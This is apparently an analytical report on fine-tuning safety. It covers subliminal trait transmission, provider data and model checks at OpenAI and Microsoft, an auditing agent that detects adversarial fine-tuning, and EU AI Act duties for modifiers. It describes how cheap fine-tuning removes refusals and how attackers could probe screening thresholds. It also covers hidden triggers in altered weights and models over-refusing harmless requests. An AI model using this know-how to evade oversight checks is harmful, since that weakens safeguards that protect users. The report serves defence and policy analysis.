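Developers increasingly train models on text that another model has written. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues showed that such text can carry the first model's traits even when it is unrelated to them, an effect they named subliminal learning. They told a "teacher" model to love owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. After discarding every reply that contained anything but numbers, they fine-tuned a "student" on the rest. The student then often named the owl as its favourite animal. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language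 Models* (2026) notes that code and reasoning written by the teacher can have the same effect, and that misaligned behaviour can also spread this way.

No content filter can remove references to owls from such data, because the data contains none. Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about the mechanism. According to the summary in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026), one small enough training step on anything the teacher writes moves the student's weights towards the teacher's. The theorem applies when the teacher and student share the same starting weights. It doesn't directly explain the owl experiment, because the teacher and student there had identical weights and differed only in their instructions.

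Subliminal learning is strongest when teacher and student share a base model, and weak when their base models differ. It also depends on the training method. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained students on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model with a preference for cats. Students named the cat 3% of the time after full fine-tuning and 87% of the time with the smallest LoRA adapter. Increasing the number of distinct examples also strengthened the effect, as did penalties meant to keep the student close to its original weights.

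LoRA protected refusals far better than full fine-tuning did in Guo and colleagues' test on 100 Alpaca examples, but here it transmits more of an unwanted trait. These measurements concern favourite animals, and nobody has shown that the trade-off holds for dangerous traits.

The trait may also stay hidden in some settings. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen student on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves. The student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the same standing instructions as in training, but in only 12.9% without them, close to the original model's 8.9%. Nief and colleagues conclude that the effect is fragile. Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each adapter size and corrected one part of that case, the claim that very small adapters transmit little. The dependence on instructions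 is a separate finding, and because of it a developer should test a model with the instructions it will have in use.

Gradient scores are an unreliable remedy. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues, 2026) tests three of them on three models. Removing whole examples worked well against a Qwen model's preference for dogs and less well for elephants, and it had almost no effect on most of an Olmo model's preferences. Excluding individual tokens from the training loss usually worked better. Computing any of the scores required knowing which animal to look for and having a model that had already acquired the preference.

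Egan and colleagues' method works without knowledge of the trait. It involves fine-tuning copies of one model on several datasets from the same teacher, then looking for a change in the weights that is nearly identical across the copies. This shared change should reflect a trait of the teacher, since the skills taught should vary from dataset to dataset. In tests with animal preferences, removing it suppressed the preference with almost no loss of performance. However, the developer must know which datasets came from the same teacher.

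### Why the developer's own filter is worth more

A developer may know where its data came from, which a filter can't recover from the text. If the developer knows which model wrote a set of answers, it can work out whether to worry about a shared base model. Knowing the source can also make weak scores more useful. Under the bell-curve assumption used above, Qwen's AUC of 0.604 corresponds to a gap of about 0.37 standard deviations between the average insecure and secure scores. A gap that small is nearly useless for judging a single example, but if one contractor supplied 100 examples, the chance variation in their average is only a tenth of a standard deviation, so a wholly insecure batch would stand out. The contractor's work might also score high for an innocent reason, such as an unusual programming style, but the developer can inspect the work or ask the contractor about it.

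A malicious customer may also know exactly where the data came from, but has a strong reason to lie about it. A provider that relied on customers' accounts of their data would therefore learn most from honest developers, who pose the least risk.

The developer can also keep the filter secret from contributors, so that anyone who plants data has to guess what will pass. This advantage shrinks if the developer uses a published tool, such as the scoring method behind SafeTulu, because contributors can run it too. Keeping the threshold and any additional checks private would preserve some of the advantage. Secrecy is unnecessary against accidental contamination, because no one is trying to get past the filter.

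An honest developer benefits from every bad example the filter catches and can tolerate many of its mistakes. Choi and colleagues' filter discarded hundreds of harmless examples along with a somewhat larger number of harmful ones, with no clear loss of helpfulness in the model. A developer can accept that trade-off, inspect doubtful cases by hand, and train a second model without a suspect source to see whether the problem disappears.

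Much of this depends on records that many developers don't keep. Public datasets often combine dozens of older ones, and a company that merges its contractors' files into one can no longer compare them. It takes almost no effort to label each example with its source, and the model that generated it, if any, when the data arrive, but this information may be impossible to reconstruct later.

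## What a provider can check in a customer's fine-tuning job

A provider usually receives a customer's data without reliable records of where the data came from. But it can examine the data before training, and because it also holds the model, it can test the model afterwards and monitor how people use it. OpenAI and Microsoft both describe such checks in their developer documentation.

### OpenAI's checks

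OpenAI began screening fine-tuning data in August 2023 with the stated aim of preserving the original model's safety features. Screening for unsafe text could only partly achieve this, because fine-tuning on harmless-looking data can also weaken refusals.

OpenAI later added tests of the finished model. *Supervised fine-tuning*, OpenAI's guide for developers, lists 13 categories in which the company tests a model after training. They include hate, violence, sexual content, instructions for self-harm and help with illegal acts, and vaguer ones such as "sensitive" data and advice that breaks OpenAI's policies. Each category has its own pass threshold. If too many answers in a category fail, OpenAI blocks the model's deployment and tells the customer which categories the model failed.

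This test is more useful to a good-faith developer than the data screen. If harmless-looking data has weakened the model's refusals, the data would pass the screen, but the model might fail the test, and the developer would then discover the damage before any user did. The test can also stop a malicious customer whose model answers harmful requests openly.

OpenAI's check covers only the behaviour that its test requests bring out. The models in Dubiński and colleagues' work misbehaved mainly when their instructions resembled their training data. The check's 13 categories also don't mention insecure code, so a coding assistant trained on a contractor's flawed programs could plausibly pass. OpenAI advises customers to run their own tests for their own use.

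The guide names the categories but not the thresholds. Keeping the thresholds private makes it harder for an attacker to train a model that only just passes, but it leaves honest customers unsure how close they are to failing. Telling customers which categories they failed helps both honest customers and attackers. OpenAI suggests using this information to decide what to retrain, and an attacker can do the same.

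### What customers report

In *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, an academic reported that OpenAI had blocked a file for training GPT-4o mini to classify political discourse. The data naturally contained crude language and political argument, and the same task had previously run on GPT-3.5. Another customer in the thread had to cut a dataset from 120 lines to 15 before OpenAI accepted it, and removed several of the lines because they mentioned politics.

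In October 2025, a customer reported in the thread *Fine-tuning blocked* that OpenAI had rejected a dataset as unsafe for GPT-4.1 mini and several other models. OpenAI's public moderation model had flagged none of the entries, and GPT-3.5 fine-tuning still accepted the file. If the report is accurate, OpenAI was screening data for its newer models with something stricter than the public tool. Stricter screening could well be an improvement, given how much the public tool missed in 2023, but it means customers can't check their data in advance. A second customer in the thread complained that they had invested time and money in a dataset and OpenAI blocked it a month later.

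The tests of finished models also produced inconsistent results. In the thread *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, also from October 2025, a customer was training GPT-4.1 mini to plan data analyses. When the model failed, the customer trained again on an older dataset that had produced a passing model, using the same settings, and this model failed too. A reply said that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent the problem, which suggests that the test was at fault rather than the data.

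Sometimes the safety test doesn't run properly, which delays an honest customer about as much as a false accusation does. Several customers described such errors in *Fine-tuning Safety Evaluation Error*, including one whose data was unrelated to the topics tested. *Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3* describes how, in February 2026, another customer's job completed training and then failed because of an internal error during the safety test.

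We can't work out OpenAI's false positive rate from these complaints, because customers whose jobs go through have little reason to post and outsiders can't inspect the rejected data. A malicious customer could post the same complaint, too. Still, the reports suggest that a check can have trouble with legitimate tasks whose subject is offensive or political. In April 2024, OpenAI counted hundreds of thousands of models that customers had trained through its service, so a check that wrongly stopped even 1% of jobs would have stopped thousands.

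### Microsoft's checks on Azure

Microsoft offers OpenAI's models through its cloud service, Azure, and runs its own checks there. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes these checks for GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Before training, an automatic check looks for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If it finds any of these above a set severity, the job fails.

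After training, Microsoft simulates a conversation with the finished model to see whether it produces harmful content in the same four categories. The company uses the same approach to test the original models. If the rate of harmful answers is too high, the customer can't deploy the model.

Fraud and malware don't fit neatly into any of the four categories, even though refusals in those areas weakened especially badly in the 2023 experiment. OpenAI, by contrast, has a separate category for help with illegal acts.

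When a job fails either check, Microsoft names the categories responsible, invites the customer to revise the data and resubmit, and doesn't charge for the job. This is fair to honest customers, who may not know that their data contain a problem. But a malicious customer also pays nothing for a failed attempt and learns which categories caused the failure.

Customers can't change the thresholds, even if Microsoft has allowed them to loosen the content filters on models they deploy. Ayala (2025) describes this problem in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, a question on Microsoft's support forum. Ayala's organisation had permission to modify the deployment filters and was building a classifier. Azure rejected its data for violence, but the organisation couldn't usefully remove the flagged examples, because a model has to be trained on threats to learn to recognise them.

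Microsoft's check can also reject data that OpenAI's tools accept. Cohen (2024), in *OpenAI Finetuning failed RAI checks, but moderation API didn't*, reported that Azure rejected a dataset for violence although OpenAI's moderation tool did not. A customer who cleans a dataset to satisfy one company's classifier therefore can't be sure that another company's classifier will accept it.

### The privacy cost of looking

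Fine-tuning data may include medical notes, customer complaints or unreleased code. The loss of privacy from checking such data depends on who can read it, how long the provider keeps it and what else the provider does with it.

At the 2023 launch, OpenAI promised that customers would own the data they sent and that nobody would use them to train other models. This promise limits how OpenAI may reuse the data but doesn't stop it from inspecting them.

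In its privacy documentation for Azure's models, Microsoft promises not to give other customers or OpenAI access to training data. It encrypts uploaded data and stores it in the customer's own Azure resource, where the customer can delete it at any time. The safety checks run in private workspaces in the same geographical area. Microsoft doesn't store training data as part of these checks, and it logs only whether the finished model is deployable.

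Such a sparse log is good for privacy but of little use in an investigation. From it, a provider could tell that a customer's models had failed five times, but not that each dataset differed from the last by a few carefully chosen examples. To see that, the provider would have to keep rejected datasets, including those that honest customers uploaded by mistake and wanted to delete.

Microsoft also monitors models after deployment. Automatic filters examine requests and answers in transit, and a separate system looks for recurring signs of abuse. If it finds any, it may select a sample for review, usually by another AI model and sometimes by authorised employees. For models deployed in the European Economic Area, those employees work within the area. Microsoft lets some customers opt out of human review and the storage that goes with it, although automated review may continue. A hospital might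 reasonably want this exemption, but opting out removes a chance for a person to notice misuse or correct a false alarm.

### What the provider sees and what it has to guess

The two companies' checks use most of the information a provider has about a job. The table shows what each kind of information can reveal.

| Information | What the provider can learn | What it still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
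| Training data | Whether they contain openly harmful text or suspicious patterns | Who wrote them and what the customer left out |
| Original model | How it behaved before fine-tuning | Why it behaved that way, if another company trained it |
| Finished model | Whether its refusals have weakened in tests | How it behaves in conditions that nobody tested |
| Account history | Earlier jobs, failures and warnings | The same customer's activity elsewhere |
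| Later use | What people ask the model and how it answers | What they do with the answers |

Use of the model after fine-tuning can provide the clearest evidence, because it shows whether anybody is asking for harmful help. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the company sorts requests to GPT-5 and later models by risk. An organisation that repeatedly sends high-risk requests gets an error and a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, OpenAI cuts off the organisation's access to GPT-5.

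Organisations can also attach an anonymous identifier to each user, so that OpenAI can block one person without blocking everyone. This would help the school from the 2023 example, where a few pupils might use the chatbot with bad intentions. But the identifiers are optional, and OpenAI currently describes blocking users mainly over suspicious biological or chemical activity. The forum complaints concern models older than GPT-5, and OpenAI may not monitor fine-tuned versions of those models in the same way.

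Intent is much harder to observe. Betley and colleagues' educational dataset differed from the harmful one only in the purpose stated in the requests, and a malicious customer could state an innocent purpose too. A provider can ask customers who they are and what they plan to do, and require them to agree to its rules. These steps may make lying riskier, but the provider still can't determine a customer's intent from a dataset.

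The provider also can't see material the customer doesn't share. This may include the documents a business will later add to its prompts, its own test questions, or the standing instructions it will use in the finished product. The provider first sees those instructions when the customer starts using the model, after the pre-deployment test.

### Comparing a customer's data with the original safety data

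Some providers have the examples that taught their model to refuse requests, often called alignment data, which neither customers nor outside researchers can obtain. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung and colleagues (2025) tested whether this data can help predict the damage from a fine-tuning job. They suspected that refusals learned from a narrow set of examples would be fragile when a customer's data resembled that set.

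Companies rarely publish their alignment data, so the researchers built their own safe models. They started with Llama 2 7B before any safety training and trained it on 52,000 conversations to follow instructions. They mixed in 1,000 or 5,000 safety examples, chosen from a pool of harmful prompts paired with answers from the safety-trained version of Llama 2.

To choose them, they compared every safety example with the data for a later fine-tuning task. Let $f(z)$ be the activations that a model without safety training produces at the end of an example $z$. For a safety example $z'$ and $n$ task examples $z_1,\ldots,z_n$, the average similarity is

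$$\bar{s}(z') = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{f(z')\cdot f(z_i)}{\lVert f(z')\rVert\,\lVert f(z_i)\rVert}.$$

Each term is the cosine of the angle between two lists of activations. The cosine is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The researchers trained one model on the safety examples most similar to the task data, another on the least similar and a third on a random selection. They then fine-tuned all three on the same task data.

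The researchers used four kinds of task data: Alpaca; a set of 16,000 chat conversations with summaries; 100 harmless requests for lists; and the 100 openly harmful examples from 2023. The models whose safety examples least resembled the task data continued to refuse harmful requests more reliably. The largest difference in harmfulness was 10.33%, apparently in percentage points, since the researchers report other differences that way.

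The most practical use for a provider would be to keep several versions of a model with different safety training and start each job from the version whose alignment data least resemble the customer's data. Hsiung and colleagues recommend choosing models this way. The provider would not have to accuse customers or delete any data. The benefit for honest customers is plausible but modest, and the provider would have to maintain and test several versions of each model. A company that only hosts another developer's model may not have the alignment data.

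The result seems to conflict with Eiras and colleagues' finding that refusals work best when they match the customer's format, but timing may explain the difference. Eiras and colleagues added their refusals to the fine-tuning data, so the model kept training on them while it learned the task. In the later study, the safety examples came before fine-tuning, which could then overwrite what the model had learned from them.

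Hsiung and colleagues also want providers to keep alignment data confidential, because attackers could use public data to choose more damaging examples. But Henderson and colleagues had recommended sharing safety data with customers. Confidentiality would hinder some attackers, but it would also hinder honest developers who want to repair or check their own models. A provider could avoid much of this conflict by computing the similarity for customers and telling them only the result.

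### An agent that investigates the whole job

OpenAI and Microsoft each apply much the same checks to every job. A human investigator would instead look at the data, form a suspicion and choose questions for the model based on it. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) gave this task to Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4, which they prompted but did not train further.

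The auditing agent could read individual training examples, request a summary of the whole dataset, and ask the original and fine-tuned models the same question to compare their answers. It could also run the 330 harmful requests from the 2023 experiment, unchanged or adapted to what it found in the data, and write small programs for its analysis. It chose which tools to use and in what order. It then gave the job a risk score from 0 to 10 and wrote a report explaining its evidence.

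The researchers tested the agent on 13 models that they had fine-tuned through OpenAI's service. Eight were produced by published attacks, and five were trained on data without a malicious purpose. They audited each model 20 times with each combination of tools, for more than 1,400 audits in all. All the attacks had got past OpenAI's existing defences, so the study shows how well an agent does with some attacks that those defences miss, but not how many attacks they stop.

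A provider has to choose the score at which it treats a job as malicious. A lower cut-off catches more attacks but flags more honest jobs. The table gives the share of audits of malicious jobs that the agent flagged at false positive rates of 1% and 5%.

| Tools available to the agent | 1% false positives | 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Standard test of harmful requests | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Questions to both models | 1.4% | 6.9% |
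| Training data | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Training data and questions | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Training data, questions and adapted test | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| The above and a dataset summary | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| The above and programming | 56.2% | 60.1% |

The test in the first row is the closest to a provider's fixed test of a finished model. It found fewer than a fifth of the malicious jobs at the stricter cut-off, because many of the models looked fairly safe when asked ordinary harmful questions. The detection rate more than doubled once the agent could read the data and adapt the test to it. This is good evidence for checking the data and the model together, whichever combination of tools turns out to be best.

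The headline figure of 56.2% is less reliable. The researchers ran 100 audits of honest jobs with each set of tools, so a false positive rate of 1% means one wrongly flagged audit. Even if the 100 audits had been independent, the true rate could plausibly be between about 0.03% and 5.4%. But the audits covered only five datasets, so they weren't independent, and other customers' data might lead to false positives more or less often.

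The detection rate also depends heavily on the cut-off. If the provider tolerated no false positives in this test, the agent with every tool would catch only 6.2% of malicious jobs. The last two rows of the table are far apart at a 1% false-positive rate but almost equal at 5%. The 56.2% is also the result for the best of nine combinations, and the researchers measured it on the same 13 models they used to compare the combinations. A new set of jobs might well produce a different best combination and a lower rate.

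Egler and colleagues got steadier results by repeating the audit. They had one agent read the reports of ten earlier audits and then investigate further before giving a final score. With access only to the data and the two models, this agent detected 49.4% of malicious jobs without flagging any honest ones. A single agent with the same tools detected 5.6%. A provider worried about false accusations would probably do better to build on this version than on the one with the highest detection rate.

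### What content moderation flagged

OpenAI's Moderation API flagged no examples in most of the eight malicious datasets. The two with the most flagged examples were adapted from HelpSteer, a public dataset of ordinary requests and answers, and the flagged material came from HelpSteer.

HelpSteer was also one of the five honest jobs, and the API flagged 10.75% of its examples, including a passage about people's fear of death. In this comparison, a provider that ranked jobs by the share of flagged text would have been more suspicious of an honest customer than of most of the attackers. Deleting the flagged examples would have removed about a tenth of HelpSteer and left most of the malicious datasets unchanged.

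### When the agent suspected honest jobs

Apart from HelpSteer, the honest jobs used Alpaca, questions about proteins and disease, text in Kashmiri, and the educational version of the insecure-code data. The agent often gave them high scores, and some of its reasons were sound. The model trained on Kashmiri text sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, though its answers were not very helpful or coherent. The agent also warned that the educational model could give people working exploits. It mistook the protein data for false medical information.

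These cases show that the score is ambiguous. The agent was told to rate how dangerous the finished model was, but the researchers counted a high score as correct only if the job came from an attack. If an honest customer's data weakened the model's refusals, a high score therefore counted as a false positive, even though the agent had found a real problem.

The difference between accidental and deliberate harm matters most when a provider decides how to respond. A customer who has weakened a model's safety by accident needs a warning and perhaps some added refusal examples. Treating that customer as an attacker would be unjust, but deploying the model unchanged could harm its users. A provider could use one score to decide whether a model is safe enough to deploy, and look for separate evidence of intent before suspending an account.

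The agent's written report could help with both decisions. Customers on OpenAI's forum complained that they couldn't find out why their jobs had failed. A report can identify particular examples and answers, which an employee could check and an honest customer could explain. The provider would have to limit how much it disclosed, since a detailed explanation would also help an attacker prepare the next attempt.

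A more capable agent won't necessarily remove the false positives. Egler and colleagues point out that a strong enough auditor can talk even a harmless model into giving a harmful answer. Comparing the fine-tuned model with the original helps, because the provider can check whether fine-tuning made the model easier to persuade.

### Cost, privacy and stronger auditors

An audit with access to the data and both models took several minutes and cost about $1, less than 1% of the $120 that the researchers paid for an average fine-tuning job. That is cheap for a large job, but more than five times what Qi and colleagues paid to remove GPT-3.5's refusals. The other tools add to the cost, and an investigation that used ten audits would cost at least ten times as much. A provider could run the fuller investigation only on jobs that a cheaper audit flagged, but it would then miss whatever the cheaper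 audit missed.

The agent also has to read customers' data. In the study, a model from Anthropic examined data and models from OpenAI's service, which was harmless because the researchers had supplied everything. A provider that used another company's model to audit real customers' jobs would be passing their data to that company unless it hosted the auditor on its own systems. It would also have to decide how long to keep the reports, which can quote the training data.

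Claude Sonnet 4 is no longer a leading model, so a current one might detect more. The choice of model already mattered in 2025, when Claude Sonnet 4 detected 20.3% of malicious jobs and OpenAI's o3 detected 16.6%, both at a 1% false positive rate and with access to the data and both models. The researchers avoided Anthropic's stronger Claude Opus 4 because its safeguards made it refuse to work with some of the material, so a provider may need a version of the auditor with special permission to handle such material.

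The researchers also suggest giving the agent access to the models' internals, which providers have. The agent could then use activation measurements like those in DataShield as one source of evidence among several. Attackers would also adapt. Egler and colleagues failed to distract the agent, but they expect that a sophisticated attacker might succeed.

### The end of OpenAI's self-serve service

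OpenAI is withdrawing the fine-tuning service that researchers used for many of these experiments. On 7 May 2026, OpenAI stopped accepting fine-tuning jobs from organisations that had never run one. On 2 July, it extended the restriction to organisations that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can create new jobs until 6 January 2027.

Existing fine-tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires their base models. Many customers will lose theirs on 14 January 2027, when the company plans to shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the mini versions of both. A customer who fine-tunes one of these models on the last permitted day will have about a week to use the result.

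*OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes the email in which OpenAI explained the decision to developers. The company wrote that its newer models follow instructions and formats much better, that prompting has become cheaper and faster, and that fewer uses now require fine-tuning. It did not give safety as a reason, so the withdrawal is not an admission that the checks had failed. The withdrawal will prevent both malicious and honest customers from using the service.

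Other providers have continued to offer fine-tuning. In May 2026, Sawers reported that businesses could still fine-tune Gemini models through Google's cloud platform, Vertex AI, and Anthropic's Claude models through Amazon's cloud platform, Bedrock. In the same month, Microsoft (2026) moved reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 to general availability with restricted access, so some customers could still fine-tune at least one newer OpenAI model through another company.

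Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes this method as training a reasoning model through rewards instead of relying only on labelled examples. Microsoft automatically pauses a job when its training and grading costs reach $5,000. Even a thorough audit would add little to the total cost of a job that expensive.

The training method also affects what a provider has to inspect. In supervised fine-tuning, a filter can check the answers that the model will learn to imitate. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the model writes answers during training and learns from their scores, so the provider also needs to check which kinds of answers get high scores. Egler and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning, so their detection rates may not apply to reinforcement fine-tuning.

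## Open-weight models and the legal duties of those who modify them

When a company downloads an open-weight model and fine-tunes it on its own machines, no provider sees the data, runs the job or tests the result. More companies may work this way now that OpenAI is withdrawing its self-serve fine-tuning. *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), an alert for corporate lawyers from the law firm Cooley, reports that companies were already turning to open-weight models for everyday tasks as fees for hosted models rose.

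### Why nobody can require a filter

Anyone who fine-tunes an open-weight model on a machine they control can leave out the data filter, and the developer who published the weights can't step in later. According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that capable open-weight models become harder to control because nobody can revoke or update the weights after release. Microsoft acknowledged the same loss of control in an industry letter supporting open weights.

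Nvidia replied, also in Axios, that attempts to weaken safeguards are not unique to open systems. The 2023 attacks through OpenAI's own service support this, although a provider running such a service can still withdraw the fine-tuned model.

A publisher could make filtering a condition of the licence, much as Qi and colleagues suggested for safety checks. To enforce it, the publisher would have to find out that somebody had skipped the filter, which is hard to detect when a person trains a model in private. A law requiring filtering would be hard to enforce for the same reason.

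EU law also gives some publishers a reason to leave out such a condition. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, exempts many open-source models from some paperwork, but only if the licence lets anyone modify the model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) interpret this as a right to alter the model without payment or other restrictions. They allow proportionate safety terms that restrict dangerous uses. A ban on using the model to build weapons would probably be acceptable, but a duty to filter fine-tuning data looks more like a restriction on modification.

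For open-weight models, a filter protects developers who choose to run it and the people who later use their models, but it doesn't stop someone who wants to remove the model's refusals. The publisher's best chance to guard against that person comes before release. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) points out that testing a model's answers can't reveal what it would do after modification. It describes audits with full access to the model, including tests of the worst behavior that hostile fine-tuning could produce. A publisher who finds the result too dangerous can still keep the weights private.

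### What the 2026 guidance asks companies to test

In October 2026, NVIDIA and Microsoft published guidance for companies that use open-weight models. Microsoft's announcement, *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026), describes the guidance as a shared list of risks with evaluations and controls. *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (Markovic, 2026) highlights two of its recommendations, that companies verify where a model came from before testing it and that they add their own safety controls.

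Test results apply only to the exact weights tested, and somebody may have altered the copy a company downloaded. An altered model might also contain a hidden trigger that ordinary tests would miss. Testing before fine-tuning also gives a developer a baseline, without which a poor score after training could be due to the original model.

Scale AI's *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026) gives a more concrete picture of what to test. Scale AI, a company that sells training data and evaluations, worked on four of the risks in the guidance:

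- **Adversarial misuse:** the user disguises a request for dangerous help.
- **Profiling:** the model sorts people by guessed traits, such as religion or national origin.
- **Excessive output:** planted instructions make the model waste tokens.
- **Overreliance:** the model fails to point out that a necessary fact is missing.

The fault found in the *SafeTune* credit-risk assistant was profiling. Scale AI's test for profiling contains 260 requests to profile people, each paired with a lawful version of the same task. After further training, which cost about $186, one of NVIDIA's Nemotron models declined 59% of the profiling requests, up from 8%, and still completed 99.8% of the lawful versions. A good-faith developer can sometimes add safety behaviour cheaply, although this model still complied with two-fifths of the improper requests.

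The misuse results show why developers should test a model in the mode they will deploy. On the FORTRESS benchmark, training lowered a smaller Nemotron model's risk score from 25.8 to 15.3 when the model reasoned before answering, and from 56.4 to 38.1 when it did not. Without reasoning, the trained model was therefore still riskier than the model with reasoning had been before the training. With reasoning on, the training also raised the model's score for refusing harmless requests from 8.0% to 12.5%, a drawback for honest users. Scale AI built both the benchmark and some of the training data, so other tests might show a smaller reduction in risk.

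On 1 December, NVIDIA followed the guidance with Model Risk Bench, a set of tools built on its work with Microsoft. IT之家's *助力AI管控* (2026) describes the intended sequence as evaluating a model, training it further to reduce the risks found, then evaluating it again. A developer who fine-tunes for another purpose can follow the same sequence to check whether the new data have weakened the model's refusals.

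These tests assess the finished model, so they apply whether or not the developer filtered the fine-tuning data. NVIDIA's *Can You Audit an AI Model for Security Vulnerabilities?* recommends auditing both the fine-tuning data, where available, and the model's behaviour under adversarial tests.

### When fine-tuning makes someone a provider in EU law

The AI Act imposes its duties for general-purpose models on the "provider", meaning a party that develops such a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. Unlike a provider in the rest of this report, that party doesn't have to host the model or sell fine-tuning.

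Under the EU AI Act, somebody who modifies another developer's model may become the legal provider of the modified version. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that the Act doesn't settle when this happens. In July 2025, the European Commission took the view that a modifier becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (roughly, the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models).

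Because those qualities are hard to measure, the Commission added an indicative test based on computing power. If $C_{\text{mod}}$ is the compute used for the modification and $C_{\text{orig}}$ the compute used to train the original model, the modifier is presumptively a provider when

$$C_{\text{mod}} > \tfrac{1}{3}\,C_{\text{orig}}.$$

Modifiers who can't find out or estimate how much compute was used to train the original model use a fixed threshold instead. The threshold is a third of $10^{25}$ operations if the original model carries systemic risk, and a third of $10^{23}$ otherwise. The Act presumes a model to be among the most capable at $10^{25}$ operations, and the Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose at $10^{23}$.

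A modifier who crosses the EU's legal threshold must document the changes, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. These duties cover only the modification and its data. A modifier based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Releasing the model as open source removes some of these requirements, but not the copyright policy or the summary.

The duties are much heavier if the original model carries systemic risk, because the Commission then presumes that the modified one does too. The modifier must notify the Commission, test the model adversarially, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Adversarial testing could well reveal that the model no longer refuses harmful requests, but none of the duties specifically requires a data filter.

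Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine anyone who legally counts as a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It is unlikely to start with fines. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the Commission's AI Office prefers technical discussions with companies and expects to use formal powers when discussions fail.

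### The one-third test in numbers

For many language models, the European Commission accepts the approximation

$$C \approx 6PD,$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. One of the Commission's own examples is an unnamed model with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 36 trillion tokens. Its training took about $6 \times (1.7\times10^{9}) \times (3.6\times10^{13}) = 3.7\times10^{23}$ operations, so the line for a modifier lies at about $1.2\times10^{23}$.

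Suppose an honest developer trains all of this model's weights on Tulu 3, the large public dataset behind SafeTulu, and a malicious person trains another copy on 100 harmful examples. The table assumes that the honest developer makes one pass over examples of 1,000 tokens each, and that the malicious person makes five passes over examples of 500 tokens each.

| Training | Tokens processed | Operations | Share of the one-third line |
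|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 36 trillion | $3.7\times10^{23}$ | – |
| One-third line | 12 trillion | $1.2\times10^{23}$ | 1 |
| Tulu 3, one pass | 0.94 billion | $9.6\times10^{18}$ | about 1/12,800 |
| 100 harmful examples, five passes | 250,000 | $2.6\times10^{15}$ | about 1/48,000,000 |

Fine-tuning doesn't change the number of parameters, so that number cancels out and the test compares only the amounts of data. To meet the test, a fine-tuner would have to process a third as many tokens as the original developer did. If the honest developer had to use the fixed threshold of $3.3\times10^{22}$ operations, the Tulu 3 job would still fall short by a factor of about 3,500. The Commission lets companies' estimates be off by up to 30%, which is too little to change the result.

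This is why most fine-tuning falls below the threshold, as the European Commission intended. The Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, but the Commission expects the number of such modifiers to grow as people spend more compute on modifications. A company below the threshold that builds a product on a fine-tuned model may still have duties for the product. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* gives the example of a company whose modest fine-tuning leaves it responsible for its AI system but not for the underlying model.

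The test suits honest developers, who would otherwise face paperwork for every small adaptation. But it is a poor measure of danger, because removing refusals takes so little compute. The malicious job in the table is thousands of times smaller than the honest one.

But the one-third figure is only indicative. Technology's Legal Edge, a law firm's blog, notes that regulators assess significant change case by case. If fine-tuning stripped the safeguards from one of the most capable models, the Commission could argue that the model's systemic risk had changed significantly, even if the fine-tuning took very little compute. It's uncertain whether this argument would succeed. The guidelines aren't legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

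Even then, the duties would apply only if the modifier places the model on the market, which means supplying it in the course of a commercial activity. A person who removes a model's refusals and keeps the model for private use would apparently owe none of these duties.

The Commission's reasoning may imply more responsibility for the original developer. The Commission justifies placing duties on those who make large modifications partly by arguing that the original developer can't reasonably foresee how the modifications will change systemic risk. But a developer can easily foresee that others could cheaply remove a model's refusals. A developer who releases a model with systemic risk should therefore probably include this possibility in the risk assessment, using tests like those UK AISI describes.

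The duties of customers who use a hosted service are less certain, because the Commission decides case by case whether the customer or the original developer has modified the model. Control over the weights may be an important factor. When a customer only uploads data and the provider keeps the weights, this factor suggests that the provider is the modifier. The guidelines interpret only the AI Act, so they do not settle the wider liability question that Qi and colleagues raised in 2023.

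### Fine-tuning a high-risk system

The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk AI systems, a category that includes many systems used in recruitment, law enforcement, credit scoring and other sensitive areas. Before a high-risk system goes on the market, its provider must carry out a conformity assessment to check that it meets the Act's requirements, including those on risk management, logging, human oversight and data quality.

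A substantial modification can require a new assessment. The EU AI Act defines such a modification as a change that was not foreseen in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. The rule has no compute threshold. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, responsibility for compliance can shift to the party that makes the change.

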